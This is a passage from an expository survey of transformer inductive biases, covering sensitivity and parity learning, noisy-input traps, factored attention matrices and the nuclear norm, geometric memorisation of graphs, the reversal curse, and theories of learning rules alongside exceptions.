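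Bhattamishra and colleagues wrote that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain the success on sparse functions, and they reported two results that did not fit the pattern. When the strings varied in length, both architectures did about equally well, and on film reviews labelled by sentiment, transformers did not consistently settle on less sensitive functions. Every transformer also overfitted when trained on 1,000 examples of the four-bit parity instead of 30,000, and the team could not get good results when five bits out of 100 were relevant.

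Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, similarly compared transformers with fully connected networks on computing the parity of half the bits in a string. Transformers were more robust to noisy labels, while fully connected networks did better on the larger, harder parities and kept improving with more data. With a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples could even lower a transformer's final accuracy, because it then learned more slowly. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used weight decay and dropout, while the fully connected networks used neither.

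### Why parity and copying the first bit fail on long inputs

Average sensitivity doesn't show how sensitivity varies between inputs. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the whole sensitivity profile, the number of strings at each level of sensitivity. For majority on five bits, 12 strings have sensitivity 0 and 20 have sensitivity 3. All 32 strings have sensitivity 1 for copying the first bit and sensitivity 5 for parity.

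They proved that with probability 1, a transformer with random weights has at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length N, where D is the size of its vectors and L its number of layers.

In the proof, bounded weights keep the attention scores bounded, so softmax spreads attention over all N positions. Flipping one bit therefore moves the vector at the final position by an amount of order 1/N. Only layer normalisation can magnify such a small change, because it divides by the standard deviation of a vector's entries, which may be close to zero. Real models cap the magnification by adding a small constant to the denominator. With this cap, any fixed set of weights can compute only constant functions once inputs are long enough, provided that "yes" and "no" outputs must differ by a fixed margin. Without the cap, the weights that cause extreme magnification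 still take up very little volume, and the theorem follows from a bound on that volume.

Neither parity nor copying the first bit has any string of sensitivity 0. The weights that compute either function on arbitrarily long inputs therefore form a set of measure zero, which a random draw has no chance of hitting, just as a random point in a square has no chance of lying on a given line. Copying has an average sensitivity of only 1, so average sensitivity would not have revealed this. Majority has exponentially many strings of sensitivity 0, so the theorem doesn't exclude it, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights that compute it occupy a positive volume.

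Yet every transformer they trained to copy the first bit of 100-bit strings learned to do so perfectly, as did those trained on majority, while those trained on parity failed. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to one fixed set of weights as inputs grow longer. Suppose a head gives the first position a score of 10 and every other position a score of 0. The first position then receives e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + N − 1) of the attention, which is 99.6% for 100 positions but only 2% for a million. Many weight settings work at length 100, but each fails on long enough inputs. The bound also applies only to long inputs. With four layers and vectors of 257 numbers, it gives N²⁷ strings, which is more than the total number of strings, 2ᴺ, until N passes 200.

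A random table has at least one insensitive string only about 63% of the time (1 − 1/e), however long the input. Random transformers therefore don't seem to have such strings merely because most functions do.

Kövér and colleagues call functions that lack such strings provably unlearnable, but their theorem covers only random weights. Extending it to trained weights requires the second step of the volume argument, which their experiments support only at the lengths they tried.

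### What else makes parity hard

Transformers can represent parity, so the difficulty is finding the right weights. Attention can average the bits to get the fraction of ones, and a feed-forward layer can then convert this fraction into "even" or "odd". For 100 bits, the layer's output has to switch 100 times as the fraction rises from 0 to 1. This is in effect a lookup table with 101 entries, one for each possible count. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) connects this kind of solution to large weights and a sharply curved loss. A small error in the weights makes the answer wrong, so gradient descent has little to guide it toward the solution. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) adds that some hand-built constructions for parity use design choices that ordinary gradient training cannot handle.

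Part of the difficulty of learning parity comes from gradient descent and is not specific to transformers. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) recounts that gradient descent cannot learn parities as a class in a polynomial number of steps when the relevant bits are unknown. The parity of all 40 bits is easier in this respect because there is no hidden subset to find, and an LSTM can update a running parity as it reads.

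Different training data can remove the obstacle without changing the architecture. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proved that a simplified one-layer transformer learns a hidden parity if its training examples spell out the intermediate results. Training then removes these steps one by one, until the model gives the answer directly. In the version studied in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), each step combines two earlier values, so a function of high sensitivity becomes a chain of functions with sensitivity 2.

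### When noisy inputs favour the wrong rule

Wrong labels did little harm to the transformers of Bhattamishra and colleagues, but errors in the inputs are a different problem. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from a clean string, then flipped each bit of the string with probability p before showing it to the network. They tested whether the network would learn the original function and label clean strings correctly.

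The original function often isn't the best predictor on the noisy data. For example, if the rule is "output 1 only if all three bits are 1" and p = 0.25, a noisy input of 111 came from a clean 111 with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. The best guess is therefore 0, as it is for every other input. A network that minimises its error perfectly will learn to always output 0 instead of learning the rule.

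Noise usually pushes the best predictor in this direction, towards lower sensitivity. For a random function of many bits, Peters and colleagues derived the best predictor's average sensitivity as approximately

(n/π) arccos[2p(1−p) / (p² + (1−p)²)]

This is n/2 without noise, about 0.43n at p = 0.1 and 0.34n at p = 0.2. Parity and majority over an odd number of bits are exceptions, because each is its own best predictor under noise. Transformers did well on sparse versions of these functions. On sparse majorities with moderate noise, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs.

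The team then tried 3,200 random functions of five to eight relevant bits. Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, with little overfitting, but often failed on clean ones. They did worse the further the best predictor's sensitivity fell below the original function's. This alone doesn't show that the architecture is responsible, because in many of these cases the less sensitive function also had a lower error on the training distribution, so any successful learner would have chosen it.

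To separate the two causes, Peters and colleagues built a case in which the original function and a much less sensitive alternative had almost the same error on noisy data. The transformers learned the alternative, which points to their bias. LSTMs also failed to learn the original function, but they memorised the training set instead. Adding a loss term that rewarded sensitivity helped some transformers learn the original function, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range. The term did not help where the less sensitive function had a clearly lower error.

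These effects required fairly high noise, applied independently to each bit of uniformly random strings. Errors in ordinary text are less frequent and less evenly spread, and the experiments do not show whether such errors could hide a rule in the same way.

### Which algorithms remain learnable at infinite width

Sensitivity measures how the output responds to the input, not how much work it takes to compute. The limit that Davidovich and Ringel proved for infinitely wide transformers, roughly T³ steps for a problem of size T, concerns the amount of work. In this limit, a trained transformer's prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to its P training examples:

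f(X) = Σᵥ αᵥ K(X, Xᵥ)

Estimating one similarity K takes about T³ steps, because it requires tracking how every position relates to every other through the attention layers. Capture allows only about log T extra examples, so P hardly increases as problems grow, and the whole sum still takes about T³ steps. Evaluating this sum is itself an algorithm for the task, so a task that needs more than about T³ steps can't be captured.

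The tighter bound of T² comes from replacing the infinite network with a large finite one, whose attention compares each of T positions with T others. Davidovich and Ringel argue that this bound also applies when the network's internal features change during training. Learning better features can reduce the number of examples a network needs, but it doesn't raise the bound on computation.

A low running time is not enough for capture. Even 40-layer networks failed at shortest paths and maximum flow, and transformers fail to learn parity on long strings even though it takes only T steps. Davidovich and Ringel conjecture that the kernel K gives most of its weight to simple functions of a few inputs. If so, learnable algorithms would have to be both fast and close to such functions, which would bring the theory nearer to the sensitivity results.

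### Whether a simple function is an explanatory one

Average sensitivity depends only on a function's table of inputs and outputs, so it doesn't show how a network computes the function or what quantities it uses. An arbitrary table can have low average sensitivity. The table of 32 random labels on five hidden bits, which transformers learned reliably, averages 2.5 regardless of string length. Majority over 51 bits, a rule that takes one sentence to state, averages about 5.7, so a bias toward low sensitivity favours the small table over this rule.

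Sensitivity also depends on how the input is written. Replacing each bit of a string with the parity of all the bits up to and including it preserves the information, but the parity of the old string is now the last bit of the new one, so the sensitivity drops from N to 1. An explanatory relation should still hold after such a change of notation, as addition modulo 97 does when its symbols are renamed. The low-sensitivity bias leads to an explanation only if the input already comes in suitable units, meaning that the process behind the data depends on a few of them or on something like their total.

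Ordinary language may meet this condition fairly often. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite earlier findings that practical text tasks have much lower sensitivity than parity, and note that the sentiment of a review often depends on a few words. But a shortcut based on one telling word also has low sensitivity, so the bias does not prevent models from learning it. Average sensitivity may also be the wrong measure for large language models. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that it does not capture the simplicity these models show in practice, where the first and last tokens consistently influence the output most. The paper also argues that the measure is hard to extend from bits to the continuous values inside a network.

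## How factored weight matrices lead training to fill in unseen relations

An attention head acts only through the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, so merging each pair of matrices into one would not limit what the head can compute. It would change training, however. When the matrices are separate, gradient descent adjusts each factor individually, which leads it to fill in parts of the product that no training example covers.

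### Two ways to fill a gap

Suppose the training data contain three facts about two people: Alice lives in Paris, Alice speaks French, and Raul lives in Paris. A weight matrix could store them like this:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

Any value of x fits the training data. If training prefers small matrices, the outcome depends on how we measure size.

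The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, regardless of their positions in the matrix. Here it is √(3 + x²), which is smallest at x = 0. The matrix then contains the three facts from training and nothing about Raul's language, like a lookup table with a blank entry.

The nuclear norm measures how many separate patterns the matrix contains and how strong they are. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of them a column multiplied by a row, with all the columns perpendicular to one another and all the rows too. The strength of each pattern is a singular value, and the number of patterns with non-zero strength is the rank. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. For a two-by-two matrix with singular values s₁ and s₂, the sum s₁² + s₂² equals the sum of the squared entries, and s₁s₂ equals the absolute value of the determinant, here |x − 1|. Therefore

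(s₁ + s₂)² = 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|

At x = 0 the squared nuclear norm is 5, so the norm is about 2.24. At x = 1 the square is 4, so the norm is 2, the lowest possible value. Raul's row is then a copy of Alice's, and one pattern accounts for the whole matrix. A Parisian who spoke no French would be an exception and would require a second pattern.

### Why separate factors favour a small nuclear norm

In a merged matrix, x is a separate weight that gets no gradient from any of the three facts, so it stays near its starting value or decays to zero. In a product of two matrices A and B, every entry is the dot product of a person's row in A and a property's column in B. The fact about Raul's city changes Raul's row, and the fact about Alice's language changes the column for French, so together they also change x.

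If each row and column is a single number, x has to be 1. Writing a for the people and b for the properties,

x = a_Raul b_French = (a_Raul b_Paris)(a_Alice b_French) / (a_Alice b_Paris) = 1 × 1 / 1

With longer rows and columns, other values of x become possible again, and something else has to favour the simple solution.

Weight decay on two factors A and B can push their product towards low rank. It penalises ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The penalty for storing a pattern of strength s is smallest when each factor holds a share of size √s, which gives ½(s + s) = s. The total penalty is then the sum of the strengths, which is the nuclear norm of the product. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) proved in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that the two penalties lead to the same local minima, within the rank that the factors allow. They also proved that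 the gap between the penalties shrinks exponentially during idealised training, so the effect begins long before training ends. In a simple two-layer linear network, weight decay of strength λ subtracts λ from each singular value and removes those smaller than λ. Weight decay on a single merged matrix shrinks all singular values by the same proportion and leaves the rank unchanged.

Small starting weights have a similar effect. Each factor's gradient is proportional to the other factor, so when both are small, the patterns with the most support in the data grow first while the rest stay close to zero.

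A third source of this bias needs no penalty. Once a network gets every training answer right, scaling up its weights makes it more confident and lowers the cross-entropy loss further, so the weights keep growing and only their direction settles. Theorists describe this direction using the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. Among all weights with a margin of at least 1 on every training example, training favours the direction of those with the smallest norm. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (2023) showed that for attention scores this norm is the Frobenius norm if query and key share one merged matrix, and the nuclear norm if they are separate. That result describes the best solution as the permitted weight size grows, which isn't necessarily the one gradient descent finds. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax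 Attention* (2024) confirmed the nuclear-norm result for gradient descent with infinitely small steps, but only for diagonal query and key matrices. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports a related max-margin theorem for a minimal model of an induction head, in which attention concentrates entirely on the matching token as training continues.

In real language models the pressure towards low rank may be weak. Kobayashi and colleagues observed that weight decay lowered the rank of attention products in language models, sometimes worsening performance. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also found that more weight decay led to lower ranks in models with about one billion weights, but the matrices stayed close to full rank at the default weight decay.

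### Correct and false inferences from the same mechanism

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether factoring alone makes a network fill such gaps. The task requires out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts that appear in separate training examples and not in the prompt. It divides 80 people into 20 groups of four, each with its own city and language. The training data contains everyone's city, but the language of only one person per group.

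The team trained two versions of a one-layer attention model with no feed-forward layer, one with separate output and value matrices and one with a single merged matrix. Both fitted the training data perfectly. The factored model also predicted the languages of the other 60 people, while the merged model failed to generalise. Since the two versions can represent exactly the same functions and were trained on the same data with the same objective, this is unusually clean evidence that an architectural choice can determine whether a model learns a rule or a lookup table.

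Huang and colleagues explain the result with the two norms. For the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, they proved that the right language beats every wrong answer by a margin of at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

where m_train is the number of people per group whose language is in the training data, and m_test is the number whose language is not. Here the bound is √(1/3), or about 0.58, compared with at least 1 on the training examples. For the smallest Frobenius norm, the margin over the other languages is exactly zero, so the merged model can only guess among the 20. The proof for the factored model fixes the attention weights in advance. It also shows only that training approaches a stationary point of the minimisation problem, which may not be the minimum.

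The bound doesn't depend on what the columns mean. Replacing "speaks French" with "codes in Java" leaves the matrix unchanged, so minimizing the nuclear norm again gives x = 1. The model then predicts that Raul codes in Java because Alice, who lives in the same place, does. One such person per group is enough to make the margin positive. The bias therefore favours a rule over a lookup table whether the rule reflects an explanatory relation or a coincidence in the data.

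Huang and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in five language models with seven to nine billion weights, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They fine-tuned each model on invented people, using five pairs of properties at a time and giving the second property for only 20% of the people. They then ranked ten candidate answers by the model's probability, with 0 as the top rank. When cities were paired with their real languages, the right answer had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13. They also tested four arbitrary pairings: cities with the wrong languages, countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with music. Putting the five answers of the right type first, in random order, would give an average rank of 2. The models did better than this in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and pairing, so they usually learned the arbitrary associations too, though less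 reliably. Huang and colleagues suggest that the real pairs were easier because they matched what the models had learned in pretraining. The experiments show the predicted behaviour but do not establish its cause, because they did not compare factored with merged weights.

### Finding routes through memorised links

Raul's language is one step away from facts in the training data. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, tested inferences of up to ten steps on a star-shaped graph. Thousands of separate arms lead out from its central node, and every node has an arbitrary name. The training data contained every link in both directions, and complete routes from the centre to the tip for 75% of the arms. In the test, the model received the tip of a remaining arm and had to give the route to it from the centre.

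The first step is the hardest because the model has to work back from the tip to choose the right arm before it produces anything. After that, each node has only one possible successor. The team therefore also trained models on the first step alone. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, accuracy on unseen arms was as high as 100%, although a random guess among thousands of arms would almost always be wrong. When the graph was in the prompt instead of the weights, transformers did no better than chance, even with only two arms.

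This success is hard to explain if the weights store the links as a lookup table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues contrast two kinds of storage, which differ in how they score a link between nodes u and v:

Associative: score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

Geometric: score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

In associative storage, the embeddings Φ are arbitrary labels, and the matrix W stores which nodes are linked. To find the first step, the model has to do one lookup after another, and without feedback on the intermediate steps, the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the length of the arm. In geometric storage, the positions of the embeddings encode the graph. If the embeddings of an arm's nodes lie close together, the model only has to pick the neighbour of the centre whose embedding is nearest to the tip's.

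The team found such clusters in the trained embeddings, including the embeddings of arms whose routes the model had never seen. When they froze the embeddings at arbitrary values, the transformer failed even after 50,000 passes through the data. The clusters also appeared in Mamba, a sequence model without attention, so they are not specific to attention. Similar layouts arose in a small feed-forward network.

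Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested the usual explanations for such structure and found none sufficient. The clusters also formed when the training data contained only single links, so the need to find routes can't be the reason. A lack of capacity doesn't force the network to organise its embeddings either, because on small graphs the same architectures could memorise every link with frozen embeddings. A lookup table was also easier to find, taking a wide network on a small graph two training steps, compared with about a hundred for the geometric solution. Finally, a star graph has almost as many nodes as links, so the geometric solution is hardly more compact. The team estimates that the two solutions differ by at most a factor of about two in the information they need and in their weight norms.

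The nuclear norm is not an obvious explanation either. In Huang and colleagues' task, the matrix has gaps, and keeping the nuclear norm small fills them. A model that memorises all the links of a graph has no gaps to fill, because the training data determine which pairs are linked. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that the norm may still have some effect, since the data do not determine the exact scores.

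They found a partial answer in a simpler model made only of embeddings. Its embeddings converged to the top few eigenvectors of a matrix closely related to the table of links, even when they had far more dimensions than they needed. These eigenvectors describe the large-scale layout of the graph, because raising the table of links to the k-th power counts routes of k steps, and the largest eigenvalues increasingly dominate as k grows. But this model has no matrix W, so it can't show why a network with both options would learn the geometric one.

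Experiments on a ring of 15 nodes suggest that training settings influence whether a network learns a geometric solution or a lookup table. With initial embedding values of typical size 0.02, as in GPT-2, a small network without attention learned a geometric solution even without weight decay. With values of typical size 1 and a low learning rate, it learned a pure lookup table, but strong weight decay or a higher learning rate led it to a geometric solution instead. These results agree with the theory that small weights and weight decay favour shared patterns, but they don't prove that the nuclear norm is responsible.

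*When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty, 2026) reports a less favourable result. Reddy and colleagues trained small transformers to name a neighbour of any node in a 60-node graph, and compared distances between internal representations with distances in the graph. All the models memorised their graphs almost perfectly, but for chains and rings the rank correlation between the two sets of distances was only 0.04. It was 0.33 for graphs in which each node has three connections, and 0.63 for "small-world" graphs, which combine local links with random shortcuts. They conclude that geometry appears only when nodes differ enough in their connections, because otherwise many arrangements solve the task equally well.

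Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Most of Reddy and colleagues' graphs had one-way links. On a one-way ring of 60 nodes, the next node is one step away but the way back takes 59 steps. The distance between two representations is the same in both directions, so it can't match both path lengths. However, they report the same pattern with two-way links. Some of the geometric solutions in the other study also zigzag, placing neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together, and a simple comparison of distances may have missed this structure. Both studies trained fairly small models on artificial graphs, so neither shows how large language models store ordinary facts.

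Organised embeddings can also help when the facts follow no pattern. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), a one-layer transformer memorised random pairings between subjects and attributes. Each subject's embedding came to hold a mixture of that subject's attributes, and the feed-forward layer learned to pick out the requested one. Once frozen, this layer could also handle entirely new pairings when given suitable embeddings for them. The embeddings therefore act as a lookup table, which the feed-forward layer reads by applying a rule.

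### The reversal curse

A language model that has learned "Alice's husband is Bob" often can't complete "Bob's wife is". Berglund and colleagues reported this failure in 2023 and called it the reversal curse. It seems to contradict the results showing that training fills in unseen relations, since the reverse fact follows from the original in a single step.

One cause of the reversal curse is the training objective. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that when a left-to-right model trains on a sentence where Alice comes before Bob, it learns to predict Bob from text that contains Alice, but is not directly trained to predict Alice from text that contains Bob.

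Factored weights don't remove the problem. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved this for a one-layer transformer using the same nuclear-norm theory. A simplified version of their matrix shows why:

| | Answer "Bob" | Answer "Alice" |
|---|---|---|
| Question about Alice | 1 | ? |
| Question about Bob | ? | x |

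The training sentence supplies only one entry, and minimizing the nuclear norm leaves the other three at zero. The missing entry in the earlier example shared a row with one known fact and a column with another, but x shares neither a row nor a column with a known fact.

To fix this, Ma and colleagues add sentences that contain no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Other researchers had already used such sentences, called an identity bridge, to help models combine two facts. The added sentences set both question marks to 1, which produces the same matrix as in the example of Alice and Raul, and minimizing the nuclear norm now gives x = 1. The relation in the question, "husband" or "wife", determines which of the two names the model gives. The proof assumes that the vectors for these two relations are exact opposites, so the model must already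 represent them as inverses.

The team then fine-tuned a one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 on 100 invented couples. Its accuracy on reversed questions stayed near zero without the bridge and reached about 50% with it. The plain identity sentences did not work in this model, so the team had to rephrase one as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat the original facts six times. The model also learned to copy the name after "the wife of", so it gave Bob as his own wife. This shortcut appeared within a few training steps and kept competing with the correct answer.

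Accuracy also depended on how many tokens a name had. It was nearly 100% for numbers used as one-token names, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. The theory treats each person as a single token and does not explain this drop. As the theory predicts, accuracy rose with stronger weight decay, from 12% at a strength of 0.15 to 55% at 0.30, but it then fell to 33% at 0.45.

Most other remedies change the order of the training text or the objective. Masked diffusion models learn to restore hidden words anywhere in a sentence, so they also learn to predict earlier words from later ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues included every link in both directions. On their large graphs, models trained only on outward links struggled to find routes in either direction, but on small graphs, models formed geometric embeddings even with one-way links.

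A model that answers reversed questions correctly may still store each direction as a separate fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two kinds of training in which models restore hidden words. Models answered reversed questions correctly only if they had been trained to predict the first name, here Alice. Ma and colleagues' recipe also meets this condition, since Alice is the answer in one of its sentences. Coda-Forno and colleagues found little evidence of a single shared fact in the models' internal representations. The forward and reverse versions looked more like separate entries in a lookup table.

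## Theory of learning rules together with their exceptions

English verbs need both a rule and a lookup table. Most form the past tense by adding "-ed", so a speaker can inflect a new verb, but no rule leads from "go" to "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, recall a long debate over whether learning both takes two separate mechanisms or one. A language model must learn both with a single set of weights. The low-rank bias of factored matrices disfavors exceptions, but the model still has to store them. Two theories from 2026 explain when one model can learn a rule together with its exceptions, and how the exceptions can interfere with learning the rule.

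### Transitive inference with one exception

In a transitive inference task, a learner sees only comparisons between neighbours in a hidden order, such as A > B and B > C. It then has to compare items it has never seen together, such as A and C. Psychologists and biologists have given this task to people, monkeys, rats and wasps. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) adds one comparison that contradicts the order.

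In one example, a model learns to compare nine items, numbered from 1 (the strongest) to 9 (the weakest). The training data contain the eight comparisons between neighbours, from 1 > 2 to 8 > 9, and the exception 6 > 4. Together with 4 > 5 and 5 > 6, the exception forms a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. No ranking can satisfy a loop, so the model has to store at least part of it. The test uses pairs of items outside the loop that were not in the training data. The two items are either on the same side of the loop, like 1 and 3, or on opposite sides, like 3 and 7.

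The expected answer for the second pair is 3 > 7, although this doesn't follow logically once the relation has exceptions. Cheng and Lippl use Texas Hold'em poker to argue that it is still a sensible guess. The relation "more likely to win than" is mostly transitive among starting hands, but it contains loops. When Cheng and Lippl picked sets of hands that matched the nine-item pattern, guesses of this kind were usually right.

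### A ranking plus stored answers

Like the theorem of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, Cheng and Lippl's solution covers a kernel model, in which training adjusts only the output weights, here with a penalty on their size. The similarity between two pairs takes just three values: κ_s for identical pairs, κ_o for pairs that share one item in the same position, and κ_d for pairs that share none. The conjunctivity factor combines them:

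α = 1 − 2(κ_o − κ_d) / (κ_s − κ_d)

Suppose identical pairs have similarity 1 and pairs with nothing in common have similarity 0. If pairs that share one item have similarity 0.5, then α = 0, and the model treats each pair as the sum of its two items. If they have similarity 0, then α = 1, and the model treats each pair as a separate entry unrelated to the others. A wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units has an α of about 0.15.

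Cheng and Lippl proved that the trained model gives a pair (j, k) the score

r_j − r_k for untrained pairs,
m·y + (1 − m)(r_j − r_k) for trained pairs, with m = α / (α + 1/c).

A positive score means j beats k. Here r_j is the rank the model has learned for item j, y is the training label (+1 or −1), and c is large when the penalty is weak. The second line equals (r_j − r_k) + m[y − (r_j − r_k)]. The model uses the ranking for all pairs. For trained pairs, it also adds a stored response that corrects a fraction m of the ranking's error.

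At α = 0, m is also 0. The model then has only the rule and can't learn the loop, so it gives items 4, 5 and 6 the same rank. At α = 1, all ranks are 0. The model is then a pure lookup table, with a score of zero for every untrained pair.

With α = 0.15 and c = 10, m is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.1) = 0.6. With no penalty, 1/c is zero and m is 1. Cheng and Lippl's formulas for the ranks then give these scores, where a positive number is a correct answer:

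| Pair | In training? | No penalty (m = 1) | c = 10 (m = 0.6) | c = 1 (m = 0.13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 > 4, the exception | yes | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 4 > 5, inside the loop | yes | 1.00 | 0.52 | −0.002 |
| 1 > 3, same side | no | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| 3 > 7, across the loop | no | 0.30 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

With no penalty, the stored response removes all of the ranking's error, so every trained pair scores exactly 1. At c = 10 it removes only 60% of the error, but all the trained pairs are still right. Untrained pairs have no stored response, so m does not affect them directly, but their scores still fall because the penalty also changes the ranks. At c = 1 the model still gets the exception right, but it gets 3 > 7 wrong and narrowly fails on 4 > 5, both regular pairs around the exception.

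### How the exception distorts the ranking

With no penalty, the ranks of items 1 to 9 are

1.15, 0.55, 0.15, −0.19, 0, 0.19, −0.15, −0.55, −1.15.

They fall from item 1 to item 4 and from item 6 to item 9, as they should, but rise from item 4 to item 6. The exception also distorts comparisons outside the loop. Without it, item 3 would beat item 7 by 0.70 instead of 0.30.

Around the loop, the ranking's three scores, (r₄ − r₅) + (r₅ − r₆) + (r₆ − r₄), always add up to 0, while the labels add up to 3, so the stored responses have to supply the missing 3. Because the penalty adds up squares, it is smallest when they supply 1 for each pair, which requires items 4, 5 and 6 to have equal ranks.

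But large ranks are also penalised. Suppose the ranking had to separate every pair of neighbours by 1, except 4 > 5 and 5 > 6. The smallest ranks that do this are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 for items 1 to 4, the same four numbers for items 6 to 9, and 0 for item 5. Item 7 then outranks item 3. The trained model ends up between these two solutions. A higher α lowers the penalty on storage and raises the penalty on ranks, so it moves the model towards the second solution. Making the whole penalty stronger has the same effect.

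Cheng and Lippl proved that when α is below 1, the ranks always fall steadily on each side of the loop, so pairs on the same side are never reversed. Pairs across the loop become much harder as the lists on either side grow longer, while lengthening the loop itself matters less. The exception creates the risk of reversal. *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* (Lippl, Kay and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting without exceptions, where kernel models with α below 1 never reverse a pair. A weight penalty often helps a model on new data similar to its training data, but here it harms the out-of-distribution answers.

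### The predicted errors in language models

Cheng and Lippl looked for these errors in four small language models: the versions of Llama 3.2 with one and three billion weights, and those of Qwen3.5 with two and four billion. They fine-tuned the models on yes-or-no questions about whether one sports team or poker hand was likely to beat another. In some runs they trained all the weights, in others only the output layer, and in others small low-rank additions to the weight matrices (LoRA).

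The models generally did better than chance on untrained pairs when the training data contained no exception. With an exception in the data, they remained reliable on pairs from the same side of the loop. On pairs from opposite sides, some models had high accuracy, while others fell below 50%, which indicates a systematic error rather than guessing.

When the team trained only the output layer, they could also vary the penalty. As they strengthened it, accuracy on 4 > 5 and 5 > 6 fell much faster than accuracy on 6 > 4. The answers on 3 and 7 eventually became systematically wrong, while accuracy on 1 and 3 never dropped below chance. The theory predicted all of this, but training an output layer on fixed features is very close to the kernel model, so the match is not a demanding test of the theory.

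The theory's broader predictions held in a harder test that trained all the weights, including those of the attention heads. Pairs across the loop were again the unreliable ones, and adding items outside the loop hurt performance more than adding items inside it. The theory did not explain why lowering LoRA's rank often improved accuracy, even though a lower rank restricts changes to the weights much as a penalty does.

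### The Rules-and-Facts model

Cheng and Lippl study a single exception, while Farné and colleagues let exceptions make up a fixed share of the data. In their Rules-and-Facts model, each input x is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule, the sign of w·x for a hidden vector w. Otherwise the label is a coin flip, which stands for a fact the learner can only memorise. The data doesn't mark which labels are facts, so they look just like labelling errors, but Farné and colleagues score the learner both on applying the rule to new inputs and on recalling the facts.

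A linear model can't do well on both. If it found w exactly, it would get half of the facts wrong, because they have nothing to do with w. Kernel models can do better because they have a second component. For large d, the whole class of kernels in the study behaves like

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²,

where ρ measures the overlap between two inputs. Two different random inputs have an overlap of around 1/√d. With d = 10,000 that is about 0.01, and its square is only 0.0001. An input's overlap with itself is 1, so both terms then count in full. The first term therefore carries the rule from one input to another, while the second acts almost only on stored examples. They play the same roles as the ranking and the stored response in Cheng and Lippl's solution.

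Any amount of the second term is enough to recall every fact if there is no weight penalty. Whether the model also learns the rule well depends on the balance between the two terms. For training with squared error, Farné and colleagues derived the penalty λ that gives the fewest errors on new inputs. As long as μ⋆² isn't already too large, the best penalty satisfies

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1].

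The storage term thus partly replaces the penalty. If it is too small, the model needs an additional penalty to learn the rule well, and then it fails to recall some facts. If it is too large, the model recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. At the right size, the model needs no additional penalty (λ = 0) and combines perfect recall with the best rule learning that any of these kernels can reach. The right μ⋆² is 0.94 times μ₁² when 10% of the labels are facts and 5.3 times when half of them are, so no single kernel is ideal for every mixture of rules and facts.

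As data accumulate, even the best kernel improves more slowly than the best possible method for learning the rule. The kernel's error on new inputs falls in proportion to 1/√(n/d), where n is the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times as much data, while the best possible method needs only twice as much. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match that faster rate and still recall the facts.

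Networks that learn their own features may come closer to both generalizing well and memorizing every fact. The team trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, and mixed in 1,228 pictures of cars with random labels as the facts. They then froze each network's features and refitted only the output layer with different penalties. The output layer that did best on new cats and dogs got many of the car labels wrong when the features were random, but reproduced all of them when the features came from a trained four-layer network. Because the facts were all cars, they were easier to separate from the rule in this experiment than in the theory.

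### What carries over to transformers

Both theories describe simplified models without attention and assume that features don't change during training. They don't give a value of α for a transformer or predict whether its attention heads or its feed-forward layers store the exceptions. The general form of the solution, a shared rule with stored corrections, may carry over to transformers, but experiments on trained networks only partly support this.

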